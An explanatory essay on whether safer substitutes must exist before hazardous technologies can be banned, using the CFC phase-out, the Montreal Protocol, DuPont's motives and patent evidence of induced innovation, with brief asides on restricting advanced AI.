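# Safer substitutes and bans on hazardous technologies

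## What is a safer substitute, and how could one make a ban possible?

A safer substitute is a product, process or practice that does the job of a hazardous one with less of the harm in question. Unleaded petrol can replace leaded petrol, and a pump-action spray bottle can replace an aerosol can. Over the past half-century governments have restricted many hazardous materials, including asbestos, mercury, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once used as coolants and spray propellants and destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Substitutes for all of these are now on the market, at least for most uses, and many people conclude that the restrictions passed because the substitutes existed. Nobody was going to give up refrigerators, but a change of coolant costs most households very little. The political scientist Roger Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory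 Egg*, "Once a technological fix is available, the politics become much easier."

A rival claim is that bans lead to substitutes, rather than the reverse. A firm has little reason to develop a replacement for a product that is legal and sells well, unless it faces a ban or a believable threat of one. On this view, people who look back later mistake the substitute for the cause of the ban. The debate usually centers on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which countries gave up CFCs. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), contrasts the two accounts of it. Pielke thinks both are right. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the matter a chicken-and-egg situation, in which there were no substitutes without regulation and, in many people's minds, no regulation without the promise of substitutes.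 The word "promise" matters because a promised substitute and one already on sale are very different things to a legislator.

A government that wants to restrict a technology needs to know whether a safer substitute has to come before the ban or after it. If the substitute has to come first, it makes sense to fund research and wait, but if the ban has to come first, waiting guarantees that the substitute never arrives. Differential technology development is one policy that assumes the substitute comes first. The 2022 paper *Differential technology development* proposes delaying or halting some risky technologies while speeding up others that reduce risk, including substitutes. The question also arises in artificial intelligence. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It might replace AI agents, which plan and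 act with little human direction.

### Terms

*Key Considerations for the Identification and Selection of Safer Chemical Alternatives* (2021), by an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines a safer alternative as one preferable to the existing option in both hazard and potential for exposure. A safer alternative need not be harmless, and it may not be viable. The group judges viability by performance, cost and commercial availability, and notes that an alternative may be unacceptable if it shortens a product's life or needs extra inputs to work acceptably.

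A drop-in substitute works in existing equipment without modification. The OECD group distinguishes swapping one chemical for another from functional substitution, in which the technology, product or service also changes. For example, when researchers found that bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in till receipt paper, disrupts hormones, manufacturers could easily switch to the closely related bisphenol S (BPS). A shop that emails receipts instead makes a functional substitution and needs neither chemical.

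People use "ban" loosely for several kinds of restriction. Here a ban is a prohibition, a phase-out is a scheduled reduction to zero, and a phase-down is a scheduled reduction to a level above zero. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is a phase-down. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), climate-warming gases that had replaced CFCs in much cooling equipment, to the Montreal Protocol. The amendment's final steps cut HFCs by 80 or 85 per cent, depending on the country, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing from the United Nations Environment Programme.

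An exemption is permission to keep using a restricted hazard for a named purpose, usually because no substitute is judged adequate. Under the Montreal Protocol, UNEP's *Decision IV/25* counts a use of a controlled substance as "essential" only if health, safety or the functioning of society requires it and no technically and economically feasible alternative is acceptable for environment and health. Even then, countries may produce the substance only after taking all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions, and only if recycled or stockpiled supplies fall short.

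### Four stages of readiness

A substitute's readiness has four stages. Asking whether one "existed" when a restriction passed is usually a bad question, because the answer depends on which stage counts as existing.

1. Known in principle. Someone can name the substitute and give reasons to expect it to work. Chemists had known the best candidates to replace CFCs in kitchen refrigerators on paper for decades, as Dugoua recounts, while still needing to learn about their toxicity and their behaviour under heat and pressure.
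2. Demonstrated. A working example exists in a laboratory or a trial. Picture a single prototype refrigerator that has kept milk cold for a year on a new coolant, with no factory yet making either.
3. Sold at scale. Ordinary buyers can get it in quantity at a price they will pay. The pump-action spray was a cheap replacement for the aerosol can by the late 1970s.
4. Drop-in. The buyer changes nothing else. BPS went into till-receipt paper this way.

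The fourth stage is stricter than it sounds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not call any alternative coolant a drop-in for car air conditioners built for CFC-12, because a mechanic must first remove the old refrigerant and, on some cars, fit a high-pressure shutoff switch.

Readiness measures how easily people can switch to a substitute, not whether they should. The pump spray was an excellent substitute but never reached stage four, because it replaced the whole can. A drop-in can also be a poor choice. BPS turned out to disrupt hormones much as BPA did, and Zhenova, in *How do you substitute a chemical or material?*, observes that chemicals that function alike often share the same hazards.

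The stage also applies to a particular use of a material rather than to the material itself. In the late 1970s, a CFC-free spray was at stage three, while car air conditioners still depended on CFC-12 and had no replacement for it on the market. The claim "there was a substitute for CFCs" was therefore true for some uses and false for others.

### What a substitute could change

When a hazardous technology has a substitute, users who give it up lose only the difference between the old technology and the new one, plus the trouble of switching, rather than everything the old one did for them. Pielke reports that the US Congress first dealt with "nonessential" uses of CFCs, meaning those with a ready alternative, and that this was politically easy because it cost businesses and consumers little or nothing.

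A substitute also changes who wants a ban. Without one, all producers of the hazard lose from a ban and oppose it together, but firms that own a substitute gain customers from it. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that regulation offered DuPont, the largest CFC maker, and a few other producers more profitable markets as CFCs became less profitable. This helps a ban pass only if the substitute's owners have political influence. If the substitute belongs to a small newcomer, the incumbents have at least as much reason to resist as before.

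A substitute also weakens the argument that society cannot do without the hazard. It does so in debate and, where the law contains a test like the one for essential uses, in law as well. The same decision has an expert panel consider which previously approved uses should lose that status. The American climate policy institute C2ES (2016) describes a related case involving the pesticide methyl bromide. Several countries used much of theirs for one application that had no substitute, and faced possible findings of non-compliance. The parties deferred the issue until two years after the expert panel had determined that substitutes were available.

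Finally, a substitute can make it cheaper for other countries to join. When negotiators met at Kigali, alternatives existed for many but not all uses of HFCs, and some worked less well in great heat. The treaty therefore set weaker terms for ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia, with later deadlines and possible exemptions. A multilateral fund pays for projects in poorer countries more generally.

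### A rule for one decision

These effects fit into a rough rule. Restrict a hazard when the harm avoided is greater than the lost value of its use, less the value of the substitute, plus the cost of switching:

H > V − S + C

H is the harm avoided minus any harm the substitute does. V is what people lose by giving up the hazard, S is what the substitute gives them back, and C is the cost of new equipment, retraining and the like.

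In a hypothetical country, an industrial solvent is worth 100 million a year to its users and does 60 million a year of damage to health. With no substitute, a ban would avoid 60 million in damage but cost 100 million, so the government should not ban the solvent. Then a chemist develops a replacement worth 70 million a year, and switching costs the equivalent of 10 million a year. A ban would now cost 100 − 70 + 10 = 40 million a year and still avoid 60 million in damage, so the government should ban the solvent, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

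The ban would have been worthwhile with any substitute worth more than 50, even one worse than the solvent. Users would have adopted a substitute worth more than 110 without a ban, because its value would have covered the cost of switching. So the claim that substitutes make bans feasible applies to those in between, which are good enough to make a ban worthwhile but not good enough for users to adopt without one.

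V can also change. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes how the most noticeable downsides of restraint grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on the technology. If the solvent's value to its users rises from 100 to 130 and nothing else changes, the loss from the ban is 70, and a substitute that was good enough a few years earlier is no longer good enough.

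The rule treats a country's gains and losses as if they all fell on one party. Real restrictions have winners and losers, and a ban that passes the test can still fail in committee because the losers are few, rich and organised. The rule can be used to judge whether a ban is worth having, but not whether it is politically feasible, so a substitute's effect on firms' interests needs to be considered separately.

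### A competitor who does not restrict

Now suppose that two such countries, identical in every respect, share a border and the same air. Each still suffers 60 million of damage, but half comes from its own solvent and half from solvent that drifts over from its neighbour. The substitute is still worth 70 million, and a ban still costs 40 million.

If both countries ban the technology, each avoids 60 in harm at a cost of 40, for a net gain of 20. A country that bans alone still pays 40 but avoids only 30, the half that comes from its own use, so it loses 10. Its neighbour gains 30 at no cost, which is more than the 20 it would gain by joining the ban. Each country therefore does better by continuing to use the technology, whatever the other does. This is called free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint while continuing the restricted activity.

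| Value of the substitute (millions a year) | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | No ban is worthwhile, even a joint one |
| 50 to 80 | A joint ban is worthwhile, but neither country would ban alone |
| 80 to 110 | Each country gains by banning, whatever the other does |
| Above 110 | Users switch without a ban |

The competitor raises the value a substitute must have to justify a ban by one country alone from 50 million to 80 million. If the neighbour's factories take over a third of the output that the banning country gave up, another 10 million of damage crosses back over the border, and the threshold rises to 90 million. Lost export sales would raise it further. For a hazard whose harm stays at home, such as dust in a worker's lungs, the neighbour's conduct does not reduce the harm avoided, so only the lost sales raise the threshold.

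In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett treats free riding as the hardest part of international cooperation, because no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states. Two neighbours who deal with each other every year may keep a bargain through reciprocity. With three or more, who can always renegotiate, Barrett holds that a self-enforcing treaty may be unable to sustain full cooperation. The remedies he discusses are payments and trade sanctions. In the example, the holdout would do better to join if a sanction cost it more than 10 million a year. But sanctions usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat may not be believable. Barrett thinks it was believable in the Montreal Protocol mainly because members worried about production shifting to outsiders.

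### How to test the claim

The first thing to check is how far the substitute had developed when the restriction passed. A substitute at stage three may have helped the restriction pass, but the restriction cannot have depended on a stage-one substitute already being on sale. Order alone can mislead, however. A company that expects a ban may develop a substitute beforehand, so the substitute comes first even though the ban brought it about. Firms may also keep a finished substitute secret. Dugoua reasons that such hidden substitutes would appear as a sudden burst of patents right after a treaty, whereas new research would appear as a gradual rise.

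A second kind of evidence is what decision-makers said at the time. Minutes, testimony and internal memoranda can show whether legislators had a substitute in mind and how good they thought it was. But people in these disputes have reasons to exaggerate, since a producer facing a ban gains by calling its product irreplaceable and a diplomat by crediting the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator at Montreal, wrote that the protocol was moving industry in directions that had been considered impossible two years earlier. Dugoua points out that his only support for this was articles from a newspaper and a trade magazine.

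Comparison is the most demanding test and the one most often missing. A list of successful bans that all had substitutes proves little, since substitutes may be just as common where bans failed or where nobody tried to pass one. The list should be compared with bans that passed without a substitute and with cases where a substitute existed but no ban passed. Dugoua makes this kind of comparison for individual molecules. She tracks patents and scientific articles on 14 candidate CFC substitutes before and after 1987, against a control group of chemicals with similar industrial uses and no connection to ozone. The evidence for whole technologies is much thinner. In *Anarchist Automation*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) codes six historical cases to examine when new technology displaces harmful side effects, but he did the coding himself and calls it preliminary.

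Hindsight can distort all three tests. Once a substitute has succeeded, its development looks straightforward, and the candidates that proved toxic, weak or too expensive are forgotten. In 2002 the *New York Times* reported that the ozone treaty had succeeded largely because substitutes were readily available. But according to Dugoua, the outlook in 1987 was for some cheap early cuts followed by rising and very uncertain costs. Researchers can guard against hindsight by using documents from the time a restriction passed to judge how ready a substitute was. Exemptions and delayed deadlines are particularly useful because they show which uses the negotiators believed they could not yet replace.

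## Were substitutes for CFCs ready before the Montreal Protocol?

CFC-free sprays had been on sale for more than a decade when governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve CFC production, but no manufacturer could yet buy a replacement coolant for household refrigerators. Much of the argument over the treaty arises because people generalise from one of these uses to the other.

### Why CFCs were hard to replace

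CFCs were themselves once a safer substitute. Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, all toxic or flammable. In 1928 three researchers working for General Motors and its refrigerator division, Frigidaire, identified CFCs as better coolants. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes CFCs as gases that do not burn, explode, corrode or smell and have very low toxicity. Over the next four decades DuPont and other producers found new markets for them. CFC-12 cooled refrigerators and cars and propelled aerosol sprays, CFC-11 formed the bubbles in foam, and CFC-113 cleaned circuit boards.

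The stability that makes CFCs useful also makes them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. The obvious remedy was to add hydrogen, which makes the molecule break down at lower altitudes. Chemists call the result an HCFC if it still contains chlorine and an HFC if it does not. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) lists an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years for CFC-12 and about 12 years for HCFC-22, which does roughly a thirtieth as much damage to ozone per kilogram.

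Changing the CFC molecule puts its other useful properties at risk. Falkner explains in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that a replacement less harmful to ozone often had to be more toxic or less versatile. It took years of testing to find out which of these drawbacks a replacement had.

### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. They soon called for a ban on CFCs in hairspray, deodorant and similar products. Substitutes already existed, since hydrocarbon gases could propel a spray and a deodorant could come as a stick or a roll-on.

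Some American companies replaced CFCs in their products before the federal government banned them in aerosols. In 1975 the household-products maker SC Johnson switched its sprays from CFCs to hydrocarbons and advertised the change. Fisk Johnson, its chairman, recalls that one industry executive had wanted the company to wait for a longer study rather than act on "emotion". Gillette and others followed with pumps, creams and sticks, and consumers boycotted CFC sprays. According to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), CFC releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about 40 per cent before any federal ban took effect. The CPSC, the US consumer-product regulator, expected the phase-out to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold in the country each year.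 Most of the others already used different propellants.

Three US agencies banned CFCs in most aerosols in March 1978. *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*, a notice in *Chemical & Engineering News*, gives 15 December 1978 as the last day for making the banned cans and April 1979 as the end of interstate shipments, with exceptions for some medicines and insecticides. The EPA (1993) calculated that the ban cut CFC use in American aerosols by about 95 per cent and removed nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption. Refrigerants and industrial uses stayed legal while the agency considered what to do about them.

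So for American sprays, the substitute came before the ban, at stage three, and the ban finished a change that shoppers and companies had begun. DuPont did not supply the substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the market moved too fast for the company to introduce its own less harmful propellant, and a spokesman complained that the schedule left it without a short-term replacement.

### Refrigerants on the shelf, 1976 to 1986

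Refrigeration had no substitute comparable to the pump spray. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone protection, told Grist that in 1974 any competent chemist could have named a couple of dozen plausible alternatives, all of them HCFCs or HFCs. Over the next few years, laboratories at DuPont, ICI and other producers confirmed that they could make these chemicals and measured some of their properties. According to Falkner, DuPont spent about $70 million on such research in the second half of the 1970s. Pielke writes that the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

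A patented process shows that a firm can make a chemical, but not that the chemical will work in a refrigerator or be safe for the people who handle it. In 1979, according to Parson's summary, DuPont reported that alternatives were possible in principle, but that all of them had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and needed ten years of research. DuPont had reason to be pessimistic in public, and Parson thinks it wanted its audience to hear that success was uncertain. Even allowing for that self-interest, the alternatives were still under preliminary study and were not yet products.

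In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its restrictions beyond aerosols and eventually to ban CFCs. Within months a ban looked less likely, and the incoming Reagan administration had little sympathy for the proposal. DuPont and the other producers stopped their research on alternatives within about a year. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 then lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, which made new restrictions look even less likely. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Customers who could still buy CFC-12 had no reason to pay more for a gas that cooled no better.

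British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the threat of regulation returned. At an EPA workshop in mid-1986, officials asked DuPont what it knew about alternatives to CFCs. Parson told Grist that the company repeated what it had said in 1979 because it had done no research since. This time, environmental advocates and EPA officials presented the same information more hopefully, and most people took it to mean that some of the alternatives would probably be usable after several more years of work and at a higher price.

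According to Maxwell and Briscoe, industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, which greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. Five years is half of DuPont's earlier estimate, so their version does not quite fit with the other account of the same period. Parson thinks the workshop helped the negotiations only a little.

### The treaty and DuPont's exit, 1986 to 1988

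DuPont revived its research into substitutes in 1986, and that autumn it endorsed international limits on the growth of CFCs. In 1987, experts from five countries convened by the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, or roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram at the prices Andersen and colleagues give. The experts also thought that companies could recover and reuse CFCs sooner and more cheaply than they could switch.

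The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993), it required them to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. A country could meet this target without replacing every use. Cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, weighted by ozone damage. A country with that mix of uses could get roughly two-thirds of the way to the target by banning these sprays, as the United States had done in 1978. American cuts would therefore fall on refrigeration, foams and solvents, which may help explain why American producers accepted a freeze but protested so loudly at a 50 per cent cut.

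The first good news about replacing CFC solvents came from the telephone company AT&T, which used CFCs but didn't make them. In January 1988 it announced a water-based cleaner for electronics that it had spent a year developing in anticipation of the treaty.

On 15 March a panel of scientists reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Within days DuPont announced that it would work towards completely phasing out the most damaging CFCs. *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of the world's supply.

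DuPont still had no replacement to sell for the main uses. In the *Los Angeles Times*' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, company officials said that alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away. HFC-134a had yet to pass its safety tests, and DuPont's environmental manager, Joseph Steed, said "there aren't any guarantees" that it would. The company had also recently tested a promising electronics solvent and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals. American factories had put CFCs into all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers they built the year before.

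The table rates the readiness of substitutes at each date using the four stages, where 1 means known in principle, 2 demonstrated, 3 sold at scale and 4 a drop-in replacement.

| Date | Sprays | Refrigerators and car air conditioners | Foams | Electronics solvents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, first warning | 3 | 1 | 1 for insulation, 2 for many soft foams | 1 |
| 1978, US aerosol ban | 3 | 1 | 1 for insulation, 2 to 3 for soft foams | 1 |
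| 1981, research ends | 3 | 1 to 2 | no clear change | 1 |
| 1986, EPA workshop | 3 | 1 to 2 | no clear change | 1 |
| September 1987, treaty | 3 | 1 to 2 | no clear change | 1 to 2 |
| March 1988, DuPont's exit | 3 | 1 to 2 | no clear change | 2 |

These placings are estimates, and those for foams are the least certain. Refrigeration gets "1 to 2" because companies had made and tested HFC-134a but had not proved it in a major application. HCFC-22 makes this placing harder to judge because it was already used in home air conditioners, but it could not simply go into equipment built for CFC-12, and it still contained chlorine. Except in sprays, substitutes for CFCs had moved only a short way towards market in the 13 years between the first warning and the treaty.

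### Parson and Pielke

Parson and Pielke interpret this record differently. Parson told Grist that the advances that proved the alternatives workable "all came after, not before" the decision to cut CFCs by half, and that the threat of regulation prompted the work. Pielke points to the 1976 choice of HFC-134a, the 1980 patent and the more than 20 patent applications DuPont filed around the time of the signing. He infers that DuPont backed regulation because it saw a commercial opportunity, and quotes the head of its Freon division, who spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market".

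Their dates are compatible because Pielke's evidence on refrigerants is about finding molecules and learning to make them, while Parson's is about getting them to work in products that people would buy. DuPont could have had a good candidate in 1976 and still had nothing to offer a refrigerator factory in 1987. Pielke is right, however, that the substitute came first for sprays.

Some of Pielke's evidence also fits Parson's argument. DuPont picked its candidate substitute two years after CFCs came under suspicion, and it gave up the research when the threat of regulation passed. The threat had returned by the time DuPont made its 20 applications, so even the early ones may have been a response to the treaty it expected. Counting one company's applications cannot settle this, though a comparison like Dugoua's might.

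Pielke himself has moved some way towards this view. His 2012 Dialogue Earth essay, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, had a section headed "Technology enabled political action", which said that DuPont's business opportunity existed solely because of substitutes. The later version adds "and vice versa" to the heading and says the opportunity existed solely because of the *need* for substitutes. The revised claim no longer requires a technology, only that somebody expects a restriction.

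Scholars still differ over how much the promise of a substitute contributed to the treaty. Parson says that industry supported mild controls in 1986 because of the science, and that alternatives had nothing to do with it. Pielke gives the business opportunity a much larger part. Litfin's chicken-and-egg formula is compatible with both views, but it suggests that regulation and substitutes drove each other more equally than the record of refrigerants shows. Each serious burst of research followed a threat of regulation, whereas the promise of 1986 rested on work that DuPont had abandoned five years earlier. The promise may still have mattered more than Parson allows, since we can't know what would have happened if DuPont had insisted that alternatives were impossible. But the negotiators evidently did not need a new refrigerant to be on sale, or even close to it.

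Events after March 1988 support Parson's account of the timing. According to Falkner, the trade press expected that year that nobody would make HFC-134a commercially before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Car manufacturers announced that they would adopt the chemical as soon as they could get it, though regulators had not yet approved it. Andersen and colleagues credit this pledge with giving producers the confidence to invest well before the treaty required it.

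### Did DuPont back the treaty for profit?

Maxwell and Briscoe make the most detailed case that DuPont stood to gain from restrictions on CFCs. The American aerosol ban had left US producers with spare factory capacity, while European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. The real price of CFCs stayed flat for over a decade. The replacements promised to be more profitable, because producers expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and few competitors had the engineering skill to make them. Buyers would accept the higher price because coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but not while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont therefore needed governments to restrict CFCs to create a market for the replacements.

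This account is more convincing about what DuPont stood to gain than about why it changed its mind. Profits on CFCs had been poor since the late 1970s, and DuPont had known about its candidate substitutes for just as long, yet it fought regulation until 1986. By then the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and both Steed and the director of the industry's lobby group thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted. Another American ban would again have shifted business to European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them too. Commercial interest therefore better explains why DuPont preferred international rules than why there were rules at all.

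DuPont did not get the 20 to 30 year transition it wanted. The EPA was asking for ten years, and DuPont accepted the Protocol's 50 per cent cut as preferable to stricter US rules.

A treaty also offered producers a profit unrelated to substitutes, because limiting the supply of a chemical that people still need raises its price. *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, in the *Christian Science Monitor*, reported an EPA projection that the five American producers could gain about $7 billion from the treaty and the resulting shortages. A stock analyst told the newspaper that DuPont's profits on CFCs had risen by half in 1987. Congress later taxed part of the windfall. DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs suggests that it also wanted to sell substitutes, since a company interested only in the windfall would have defended the 50 per cent cut and kept producing.

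DuPont said that science alone drove its decision of March 1988. One of its officials, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. He may have been telling the truth, since on Maxwell and Briscoe's account the company had made its commercial choice two years earlier. Falkner also doubts the scientific explanation, because no particular policy followed from the new findings and most of the industries that used CFCs still thought the treaty sufficient. He argues that DuPont expected the rules to tighten and moved first so that it could help design an orderly phase-out. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of the company's sales, so it could afford the risk.

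Some critics link DuPont's change of position to patents. Greenpeace quotes Mostafa Tolba, the former head of the UN Environment Programme, as saying in 1990 that industry had supported the treaty because CFCs had lost their patent protection and new compounds would be more profitable. Maxwell and Briscoe agree about the profits, but the loss of patent protection explains little, because the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, some four decades before DuPont changed its position.

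Not all of the expected profits from substitutes materialized. Electronics firms refused to wait for a drop-in solvent and switched to water-based cleaning or to soldering that required no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Andersen and colleagues estimated that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to fluorinated replacements.

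In a more dramatic version of the profit story, DuPont had secretly perfected a substitute, and the US delegation pushed the treaty through to help it beat its European rivals. This is hard to reconcile with DuPont's position in March 1988, when it was still waiting for safety results on its main refrigerant and had just seen a solvent fail. Parson told Grist that the story first appeared in print in 1993, in the journal *International Environmental Affairs*, after two researchers interviewed executives at ICI and repeated what they heard without checking it. Parson does not name the article, but his description fits one by Sanford Weiner and James Maxwell on the British response to ozone depletion. Maxwell's paper with Briscoe four years later describes the breakthrough only as something that European producers feared. ICI's executives may well have believed the story, since it explained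 their rival's sudden change of heart.

### What the world could have done in 1975

Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if governments had acted on the first warnings. In their scenario, CFC use falls by 97 per cent in sprays in 1975 and by half in insulating foam. HCFC-22 replaces a fifth of CFC-12 refrigerant from 1980, and better servicing reduces leaks. They left out HFC-134a because nobody was producing it commercially. They then estimated when each year's CFCs would escape and how much chlorine would have reached the stratosphere. Spray cans release CFCs at once, but insulation releases them over decades.

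Peak chlorine over the middle latitudes would have been about 20 per cent lower, and chlorine there would have returned to its 1980 level about 20 years sooner. A smaller Antarctic ozone hole would still have formed because of CFCs released before anyone knew of the danger.

The scenario somewhat overstates which substitutes were available in 1975. It assumes that all use of CFC-113 ends that year, but the AT&T cleaner that makes this plausible dates from 1988. The savings in insulation are based on a German announcement from December 1989. Willi and colleagues argue that firms could have made these advances earlier if governments had pressed them. That is quite possible, but regulation would then have had to prompt the development of substitutes. They add that the science was still uncertain in the 1970s and that nobody had a credible estimate of the costs, so they do not call the actual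 path unreasonable.

Cosmetic and convenience sprays accounted for about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976, and North American companies showed within two years that they could make nearly all of these sprays without CFCs. Substitutes were therefore on sale for more than half of the CFC market almost from the start. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands joined the United States in banning CFC sprays, but most other countries did not, even though substitutes were available.

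The alternatives to CFCs in aerosols were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry switched on its own initiative, with government support. European aerosol companies told their governments that no alternatives existed, even though, as Andersen and colleagues point out, the sprays they sold in the United States were already free of CFCs. Converting a factory took some investment, but cost was not the main obstacle. Most firms saw no need to convert as long as CFCs stayed legal at home. After the treaty, they hoped at first for a substitute that would work without changes to their equipment, and CFC producers offered them HCFC-22. Then a few companies began to advertise "ozone friendly" cans, and within two years of the signing, European companies were switching in large numbers to hydrocarbons, the propellants that SC Johnson had adopted in 1975.

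## Do bans need substitutes first, or do they bring them about?

DuPont stopped its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation receded and restarted it when the threat returned. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning research and invention that people undertake because an existing technology has become more expensive or because they expect it to. John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), where he argued that when one input to production becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Later economists added that inventors respond to regulation and to the size of the market for an invention. A restriction raises the cost of using a hazardous technology much as a price rise would, and a firm that expects a ban has to plan for that cost becoming higher than any customer will pay.

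Economists have measured the effect mostly with energy prices. According to Dugoua, David Popp estimated in 2002 that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices increases patents on energy-saving technology by 0.6 per cent in the short run and about 3.5 per cent in the long run, with an average delay of 3.7 years. For clean cars, other economists found a much stronger response to petrol prices, of 8 to 10 per cent. Dugoua and Gerarden (2025) found in *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition* that when natural gas prices rise, most of the extra inventions in clean electricity come from people already in the field.

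### Barrett's prediction

Even if restrictions bring substitutes about, the standard theory of environmental treaties suggests that governments would seldom agree to restrict a technology before substitutes exist. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined how far free riding limits what treaties can achieve. When cuts in pollution are expensive, a country saves a great deal by staying out, and members who punish it by polluting more also hurt themselves. Barrett concluded that many countries will join only when cuts are cheap, and that they would then have made most of those cuts without a treaty.

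On this theory, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it required little. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler supported this reading with a 1987 analysis in which the EPA estimated that the treaty's benefits, mostly avoided cancers, would far exceed its cost to industry. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared the CFC emissions expected if countries acted alone with those expected if they cooperated, and concluded instead that the treaty had a real effect.

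Dugoua argues that governments and companies only expected the cuts to be feasible by the deadline, and that companies still had to do the research to make them feasible. Dugoua is objecting to a common reading of Barrett, which takes "cheap" to mean that substitutes existed.

### Patents and articles on 14 molecules

Dugoua tried to measure how much of that research the treaty brought about. She took 12 of her 14 candidate substitutes from a December 1988 report on how such chemicals would behave in the atmosphere, and the other two from histories of the treaty. She then searched the text of about 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name the molecules go by, including 39 other names for HCFC-22. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mention at least one of the 14.

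Mentions might have risen after 1987 for an unrelated reason, such as a general boom in chemical research. To guard against this, Dugoua compared the substitutes with chemicals from the hazardous air pollutants, an American legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. She chose the 28 whose trend before 1987 was closest to the substitutes'.

Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the substitutes. If yearly patents per chemical rose from 5 to 30 among the substitutes and from 5 to 9 among the pollutants, the estimated effect would be 25 − 4 = 21. Dugoua's actual estimate for 1988 to 1992 is also about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute, a rise of almost 400 per cent from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles she found about 13 extra a year up to 1995, a rise of 576 per cent, which she rounds down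 to 500 in her summary. The effect becomes statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles.

Dugoua adjusts these estimates for the subject matter of the documents, so she leaves out years in which no document mentioned a given molecule. When she includes those years and drops the adjustment, the effect falls to about 17 patents and 8 articles.

A single patent often names several substitutes, so the calculation also counts some patents more than once, turning 3,270 patents into 5,999. Dugoua therefore ran a second analysis that counts each document once. She compared the 14 substitutes, taken together, with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of air pollutants whose record up to 1985 matched theirs. The substitutes later had 84 more patents and 49 more articles a year than the mixture. As a check, she repeated the analysis for each pollutant as if the treaty had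 covered it, and few showed a comparable gap.

| Estimate | Rise in patents | Rise in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, Dugoua's preferred version | about 400% | 576%, summarised as 500% |
| Difference-in-differences, keeping years without mentions | about 300% | about 350% |
| Synthetic control | about 135% | about 180% |

The middle row applies her smaller estimates to the same starting averages. Patenting more than doubled even by the synthetic control figures, which are the safest to rely on.

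The headline percentages are the same in the 2021 working paper and the June 2023 manuscript, which Dugoua finished three days before the *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted it. In the abstract published there in 2025, Dugoua gives no percentages and claims only that the protocol increased science and innovation on alternatives. The 2021 paper also concluded that the regime after Montreal had triggered "almost all" of the research on CFC substitutes, but Dugoua left that claim out of the 2023 manuscript's conclusion. The weaker conclusion fits better with the $70 million that DuPont had already spent in the 1970s.

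A doubling of patents is modest given the price rise companies faced. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. On that basis, each 10 per cent rise in price brought 1.4 to 2.7 per cent more patents, which is within the range Popp found for energy. The treaty threatened an unusually large rise in cost, and chemists' response was not unusually strong for a rise of that size.

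### Other explanations for the rise

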